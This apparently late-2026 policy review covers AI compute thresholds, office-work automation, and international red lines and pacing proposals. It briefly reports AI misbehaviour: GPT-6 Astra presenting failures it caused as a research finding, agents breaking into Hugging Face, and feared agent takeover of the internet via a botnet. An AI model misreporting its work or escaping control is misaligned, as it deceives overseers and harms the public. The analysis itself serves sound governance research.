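*Frontier AI Auditing* attributes the weaker link to two uses of compute that have become more important since the first limits were drafted. One is reinforcement learning, which the laws now mostly cover. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original training run, and the EU counts all compute used for training. The other is compute used while the model runs, and none of the regimes compared in *Beyond Training* attaches a duty to it.

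Running a model for longer can make it much more capable. The simplest method is to let it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, might find a working exploit for a certain kind of software flaw one time in ten. Thirty attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 96%. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the thirty attempts would use about 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the number used to train the model. The model would stay below the EU's limit on training compute even if someone ran it a million times.

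Repeated attempts work well for exploits because the user can immediately see whether an exploit works. They help much less where checking an answer is slow or difficult, as in laboratory biology. In practice, attempts are also not independent, since a model tends to make the same mistake each time it tries a problem.

Developers can also avoid the limit during training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers and gains much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it for a harmful purpose may therefore use far too little compute for any regulator to notice, even if the finished model counts as large.

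*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker, who concluded from such problems that fixed compute limits are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

### Using the number as a first filter

The Frontier Model Forum and *Beyond Training* both treat a compute limit only as a first filter, and few supporters of such limits claim that compute measures danger. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the limit has to do some testing and paperwork, and the authorities can then leave the model alone. Missing a dangerous model below the limit is a more serious mistake, so this defence of compute limits depends on whether someone has the power to apply the rules to that model anyway.

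Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model of any size as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, benchmark results and the number of users. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore still become subject to the Act's strictest duties despite its low training compute.

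The Commission can also change the number without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, treats 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a compute limit to restrain AI development worldwide, recommends the same mix of a simple number and an expert panel that meets regularly to revise it.

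To designate a model, officials need evidence of what it can do. Compute was attractive as a threshold because that evidence is hard to get. The developer of a model below the compute limit has no duty to run the relevant tests or share the results, so officials can designate the model only as fast as someone outside the company can test it. If the model is open-weight, the evidence may arrive after thousands of people have downloaded it.

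California's procedure is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Another option is to define frontier models relative to the best model available, as *Frontier AI Auditing* does by including models whose general performance is no more than a year behind it. This definition cannot go out of date the way a fixed number can. But nobody can apply it until a model exists, so the law would no longer give early warning. The definition could also miss a specialised model that scores poorly on general tests.

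### Federal bills after the 2026 elections

As of early December 2026, no US federal law sets duties for frontier models. The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors. It grew out of a draft the two released in June. That draft would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

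The July bill combines compute with money. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes three tiers of cumulative duties.

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
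| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing checks by a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records |

The spending tests are a sensible addition, because a developer can make its training more efficient but will find it harder to hide billions of dollars in costs. They still leave a gap, because a developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. One that had spent $5 billion on research but had not yet sold much would face only the lightest duties.

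Compute plays no further part once a developer is covered. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful oversight, or evading control. An emergency order could last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, and could be renewed only after a new finding. The bill is much vaguer about when the government should intervene than about which companies it covers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, and asks what evidence would count.

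A plainer flaw is that its compute limit could not be lowered without another law from Congress. A new official at the Commerce Department would review the limit at least every two years, taking into account gains in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, but could only raise it. Raising it would keep ordinary models under the limit as computing gets cheaper, but would not address dangerous models that need less compute than before. At the newer published rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold between reviews.

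The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the House will be under new leadership, although the bill's six listed sponsors are split evenly between the parties. Even if the new Congress passed the same text on its first day, developers would not have to publish their frameworks until January 2028.

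*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlined a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November, after the elections. The bill has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The announcement applies these duties to "frontier" AI without giving a numerical threshold, and the sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's text.

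The two proposals differ most on whether states can set their own rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further. California is already preparing to do so. On 18 November it published recommendations for mandatory safety standards set by the state.

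## Automation of office work

The laws and safety frameworks described so far have no threshold for AI that can do the whole job of a remote worker, meaning anyone who works entirely through a computer, such as an accountant or a web designer. Besides completing tasks, these workers have to find out what clients want, keep track of projects for months and notice when something has gone wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called an AI that could do all this a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024), because an employer could take it on much like a new colleague.

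The safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks would do little to prevent job losses from office automation. Those losses would come from paying customers using a model as its developer intended, so refusals and account checks would only stop customers from using what they paid for. Preparation falls to the governments that run unemployment benefits, training schemes and taxes, and they have no agreed test for when to act.

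### Amodei's and Korinek's warnings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known warning in May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports his view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios expected employers to stop opening new positions first, then stop replacing people who leave, and then replace existing staff.

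Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei's emphasis has since shifted several times. In January 2026, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June, he wrote that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

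The May argument depends on how much more customers want to buy:

workers needed = output demanded ÷ output per worker

If each worker produces ten times as much, demand must also rise tenfold to keep employment steady. If demand only triples, employers need 30% of their original staff. If AI does 99% of the work, demand must rise a hundredfold to keep the same number of jobs. Once AI can do the whole job at a competitive price, more demand for the work no longer creates jobs for people doing it.

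The economist Anton Korinek described three possible futures to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in April 2025, according to the Darden School of Business, where he teaches. In one, AI raises productivity modestly, much as the internet did. In the other two, it comes to match humans at every cognitive task, either over 10 to 20 years or within two to five. He thought the fastest was closest to what the AI companies were predicting and said that, if they were right, "it's crunch time now". He argued that institutions should plan for all three.

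In an earlier paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how automation could affect wages. They treat work as a collection of tasks of varying complexity, with AI taking over the simpler ones first. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, wages can keep rising. If human abilities have a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse, and they can start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) forecasts much milder effects, with total productivity rising by less than 1% over ten years. But he assumed that companies would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in that time, and that share is disputed.

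In September 2026, Anthropic outlined how the US job market could change under three levels of disruption. Jassem (2026) writes in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* that losses on that scale could occur within four years.

### Testing for the whole job

Researchers have tried to measure how close AI is to this threshold by giving it work that people are paid to do, but their results differ widely.

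| Test | Work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, including design, video and data analysis | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | GPT-5.4: 83% (March 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 75.5% (2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Research, writing and design | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% on average, but no task up to standard (November 2026) |

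The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a market test. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the median time a professional took to complete a project as 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

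The best score on the benchmark was 2.5% when it came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise to 15.8%, a result that predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The rise came partly from better models and partly from the test setup, which gave each AI worker an AI critic that sent back poor work and allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project.

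At that limit, with about one project in six succeeding, each accepted project could cost up to $950 in computing. Freelancers earned $600 on average. AI prices are falling quickly, so this comparison will become outdated, but it leaves out the cost of identifying the acceptable projects.

Checking the work is also difficult. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, and an evaluator had to open the model to see this. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

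The benchmark's results also undermine the common practice of forecasting automation from time horizons. This practice relies on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI, but success on these projects did not fall as their length increased. Models could take minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music. A longer time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of when AI could replace a music editor.

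AI systems score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval (2025) because it is a narrower test. The AI is given the instructions and reference files for each task. Professionals then compare its document, spreadsheet or presentation with one made by an expert, without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists similarly high scores for banking, law and consulting.

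Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on all three tests to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI can automate a profession. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. That objection is reasonable for someone tracking the best models, but a labour ministry also needs to know about ordinary occupations.

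The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. The October version of the test gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would still have needed to be rejected or revised. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

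In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness if they work unsupervised.

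These tests cover one small organisation, and its staff set the standard. They also understate how much of its work AI can do, because Epoch had removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually complete in one try. The evidence still fits the freelance results. By December 2026, AI could do many parts of office jobs to a professional standard, but no published test showed it doing a whole job.

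### What has happened to jobs

Unemployment has not risen as Amodei feared. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no material effect from AI. The US unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, and unemployment among people in the jobs most exposed to AI had not worsened relative to other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he found that employers had become slower to hire young people for exposed jobs.

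Unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of that slowdown. US surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are not counted under any occupation. Employers can also shrink their junior staff without layoffs. If a company with 100 junior employees loses 30 in a year to promotions and resignations and hires only 15, it will end the year with 85.

Payroll records avoid the first problem. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace tasks instead of helping people with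 them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

The timing gives some reason to doubt that AI caused the decline. It began when models were far weaker and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom as interest rates rose. The Stanford economists controlled for shocks that hit a whole company, but a company short of money may cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

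By contrast, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. Their data ended in 2024, before companies had capable agents. They also studied exposed occupations as a whole, so the small average effect could include a large one on new recruits, who make up a small part of the workforce.

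Most companies are still at an early stage of using AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share exceeds 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

AI may increase the amount of work done much more than it increases final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade customers to use the software.

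Students seem to have reacted before employment figures clearly showed whether AI was replacing programmers. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. The decline reflects students' expectations or recent graduates' difficulty finding work, so it is weak evidence that AI has replaced programmers. If students are wrong about future demand, the US will have fewer programmers than it needs in four years.

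Some demand has shifted to AI-related projects instead of disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that these projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies profit from such projects, and the finding doesn't show whether the new work needs the skills of displaced workers such as illustrators.

### How long slow adoption could last

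Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades to spread. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. A laboratory breakthrough does not speed up the later stages much, because training people, dealing with regulation and guarding against serious errors all take time.

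Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Early factories replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors. They also point out that counting the people who have tried AI exaggerates adoption, since early surveys found that users relied on it for only a small part of their working hours. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will see disruption building in the statistics and have years to respond.

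The main reply is that capable AI agents may require less reorganisation than electric motors did. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electricity, but a drop-in remote worker could use a company's existing email, files and software. Aschenbrenner argues that companies may still be adapting to weaker systems when these agents arrive. The economic effect could then be sudden, because the more capable agents would also be easier to adopt.

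Checking costs give another reason to expect a jump. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking the AI's version takes c hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failure, the expected time is

expected hours = c + (1 − p) × T

A worker might need four hours to do a task and one hour to check an AI's attempt at it. If the worker redoes the task whenever the AI fails, the average total is 4.4 hours at a 16% success rate, three hours at 50%, and 1.2 hours at 95%. Using the AI saves time only if its success rate is above 25%, and the last big saving comes when it is reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work. A job can therefore stay almost unchanged for years while a model steadily improves, and then change quickly.

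Epoch's experience supports part of this. Once Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart most of the time, Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work and did not need to reorganise on the scale of a rebuilt factory. But a chart is easy to check, and mistakes in it do little harm. A hospital or bank that gave an agent the same freedom would have to decide who can grant it access to records and who is responsible for its mistakes.

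Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the evidence up to 2026 better, since profits and software releases have risen much less than the use of AI. But that evidence comes from systems that still need supervision, so governments cannot use it to predict how quickly employers would adopt systems that do not. A planner who relies on slow adoption is assuming that the next systems will spread as slowly as current ones.

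### What social insurance could absorb

Rosman (2026), in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, urges South Africa to stress-test its economic policies against rapid automation of cognitive work. US unemployment insurance can be roughly tested in the same way. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, typically replacing around 40% of earnings. In recent years, about three in ten unemployed people have received them, a share that would probably rise in a wave of layoffs. The table assumes a labour force of 170 million and an average benefit of $475 a week.

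| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Yearly cost if 30% receive benefits | Yearly cost if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (June 2026) | 7 million | $53 billion | $88 billion |
| 10% (low end of Amodei's warning) | 17 million | $126 billion | $210 billion |
| 20% (high end) | 34 million | $252 billion | $420 billion |

The federal government has paid more than this before, through pandemic unemployment programmes that paid out about $900 billion. That total is implied by the Government Accountability Office's 2023 estimate that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of the benefits, or 11% to 15%. Congress approved the programmes two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. It chose a flat supplement of $600 a week partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's wages.

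The rules may therefore be more of a problem than money. Regular benefits end after six months on the assumption that a laid-off worker will find similar work, which would be a bad assumption for someone whose occupation was disappearing. Denmark pays insured workers for up to two years. Long recessions and pandemics are imperfect comparisons, since most of the old jobs came back afterward.

US unemployment insurance gives the least protection to new graduates, the group with the clearest signs of harm from AI. A person must normally have worked to qualify for benefits. States also charge employers a higher tax rate if they have laid off more people, but an employer's rate does not rise if it only stops hiring graduates.

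Retraining has a mixed record. The main US scheme for workers displaced by trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, has not been able to accept new groups of workers since its authority lapsed in July 2022. A large randomised evaluation of the general federal training programmes found that access to training money did not raise participants' earnings within 30 months. Programmes that prepare people for particular industries have done considerably better, as Lawrence Katz and colleagues showed in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). But one of those industries, information technology, is now among the most exposed to AI.

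In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed wage insurance, tax breaks for employers that keep staff, training subsidies and better labour statistics, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). If demand for human work fell permanently, he would add a basic income and raise taxes on companies and capital gains. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job. The US has offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Studies found that it got people back to work sooner. It excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, a limit that would rule out many former office workers.

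Taxes would also have to change if income moved from employees to companies. Individual income and payroll taxes supply roughly five-sixths of US federal revenue. Under 2025 rules, an unmarried worker earning $80,000 and their employer together pay about $21,000 of these taxes. If the employer automated the job and kept as profit the $86,000 it had spent on salary and payroll tax, it would pay about $18,000 in corporate tax. The government would lose more revenue if the savings went to an AI company with no taxable profit, or to customers as lower prices.

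In 2025, Amodei suggested to Axios that the government might take 3% of the revenue from each use of a model. Axios wrote that this could eventually raise trillions of dollars, but raising $1 trillion in one year would require $33 trillion in AI revenue, more than the entire US economy produced in 2025. Raising the $210 billion in the table would require $7 trillion. A 3% tax could help pay for training or wage insurance long before it could support a fifth of the workforce.

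One part of US unemployment insurance already works like an if-then commitment. A state must offer 13 extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming them reaches 5% and is at least a fifth higher than in the same period of the previous two years. This rule does not depend on a definition of a remote worker or a forecast of AI progress, but it would miss graduates looking for their first job, because they cannot claim. A second trigger based on employment among people in their early twenties would detect the kind of decline seen in the payroll records, even if economists had not agreed that AI was the cause.

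## International red lines and proposals to slow development

Company policies and national laws cover only some developers, and a model trained in one country can do harm in any other. Some campaigners therefore want governments to agree on red lines, meaning capabilities or uses of AI that no country will develop or allow. Others, including the heads of several AI companies, want to slow development of the most advanced AI so that safeguards can catch up. Neither idea had led to a binding international limit on AI capabilities by early December 2026.

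### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. According to the OECD, it launched on 22 September 2025 with support from more than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organisations. By July 2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations supported it.

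The signatories include the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and senior Chinese academics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, also signed. Z.ai, the Chinese company that still had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, signed as well.

The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but endorses none of them, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats.

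| Example of a red line | Closest existing agreement |
|---|---|
| AI making nuclear launch decisions | US and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation of 2021, adopted by 193 states |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Decision in November 2026 to start drafting rules |
| AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction | Treaties against biological and chemical weapons; company safety frameworks |
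| Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Company safety frameworks |
| AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human authorisation | Statement by leading scientists, 2024 |

Governments have gone furthest on the first three examples, which restrict what people do with AI. A government can promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions without measuring how capable any model is. The last three depend on what a model can do, so someone has to test the model.

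What these capability limits cover also depends on their wording. A ban on AI improving itself without human authorisation would not apply to a company whose staff approve the work, as they do at Anthropic, where AI has sped up research. The cyber example includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The growing backlog of unpatched flaws suggests discovery may already have outpaced repair, even if exploitation has not.

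The campaign's plan for 2026 was more modest than its call for an enforceable agreement. It hoped states would endorse initial red lines at the Delhi AI summit in February and that a UN meeting in July would help define verifiable ones. By December, the campaign wanted either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. Its July progress report describes six workshops and contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries, but mentions no endorsement from the Delhi summit. On 5 December, with less than four weeks left in the year, an enforceable agreement looked unachievable by the end of 2026.

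### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks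 included this agreement.

The incident channel is probably the most useful result, because the two governments can use it without agreeing on what counts as a dangerous model. It could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it would help mainly after something had gone wrong, and nothing announced in either month limits what a developer may build.

On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

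Governments held discussions for 13 years to reach this point, while the red lines campaign allowed 15 months for a much broader agreement. Even if the experts finish on time, they will deliver their text almost two years after the campaign's deadline.

Many countries would also struggle to carry out an agreement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, found that most had institutions responsible for AI but were weaker at technical testing and verification. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review used public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements, and it left out military AI.

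### Why researchers are divided over red lines

Even willing governments would have to decide where to draw the line. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers where to draw it for one threshold, the automation of AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

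Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good way to address it. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. This is looser than the campaign's definition, which is an outright ban.

Even supporters saw three difficulties. The first was defining a red line. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. The second was verification and enforcement, which a researcher at a frontier company called "a nightmare". Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, where outsiders would find them hardest to inspect. The third was timing in a competitive field. A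 former employee of a frontier company said that a red line set too early could "handicap beneficial development", while one set too late would be useless when people needed it.

The evidence on biological weapons illustrates how hard it is to specify a red line. A red line at expert virologists' average score on the Virology Capabilities Test would have been easy to check, and OpenAI's o3 would have crossed it. But a ban based on the test would have blocked a widely useful model that, judging by the later laboratory trial with beginners, seems to have given novices modest practical help.

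A red line set at substantial practical help for novices would match the danger more closely, but even that long and costly trial left it uncertain how much a model helps them. A vaguer line can therefore make the timing worse, because people may still be arguing about whether one model has crossed it when the next is released.

A treaty could reduce this problem by describing the danger in general terms and letting an expert body update the tests. The parties would then have to trust that body, and a government that disliked a result could dispute the test.

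Some of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Field and colleagues write in their summary that almost all participants favoured such measures, although they count only five who clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Governments can require reports before anyone knows exactly where the danger begins. Reports alone do not stop development, but they could show when a limit was becoming necessary.

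The study is more useful for its arguments than for its numbers. Only 14% of those invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or referrals, and the interviews predate the acceleration and the break-ins of 2026.

### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

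Pacing is milder than pausing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when developers, in one country or worldwide, build AI above a specified capability threshold. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

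In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly. He still opposes a pause, which he had earlier dismissed as "just not possible" in the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He said he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

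Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and those countries would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a US law. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises what they would do.

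| Principle | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Assess the risks; disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Before release and during internal training | Government or licensed testers can block either |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuously | Outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access |
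| Speed limit | When a company has a significantly more capable model | Wait before using it to improve the next one |
| Pacing | When a model reaches a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | No training or deployment |

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The last rule is a legally binding if-then commitment, so it would face the same problems of definition as a red line. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas.

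### What a waiting period would slow

The speed limit is the most novel of the five and the easiest to check, because checking it depends more on counting days than on measuring progress. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes to pressure from investors and competitors. During those 14 days, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work.

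The time lost is less than the length of the wait, since researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the next model takes longer to build than the wait lasts, then

days lost = w × (1 − 1/k)

where w is the wait in days and k is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the previous one.

| Wait | Days lost if research goes 1.5 times as fast | Days lost if it goes 10 times as fast |
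|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 | 13 |
| 60 days | 20 | 54 |
| 90 days | 30 | 81 |

The rule delays little progress when each model is a modest improvement, but much more when a model greatly speeds up research. In an extreme case, each new model could build its successor in a day. A 14-day wait would then limit the company to about 24 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. The 14-day wait would prevent an almost instant runaway, but 24 generations a year could still be far too many to test properly.

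Someone must also decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait, and for now Anthropic does this itself. The exception for safety work creates another gap, because a better method for training models to follow instructions may also make them more capable.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens already moved, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). These steps go beyond what its safety policy requires, but Anthropic calls them experiments and has not made them permanent.

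Amodei cites competition as his reason for not going much further alone. He writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week delay is substantial. A company that fell behind would also lose influence over the others, which he thinks copy good safety practices from the leader. He adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

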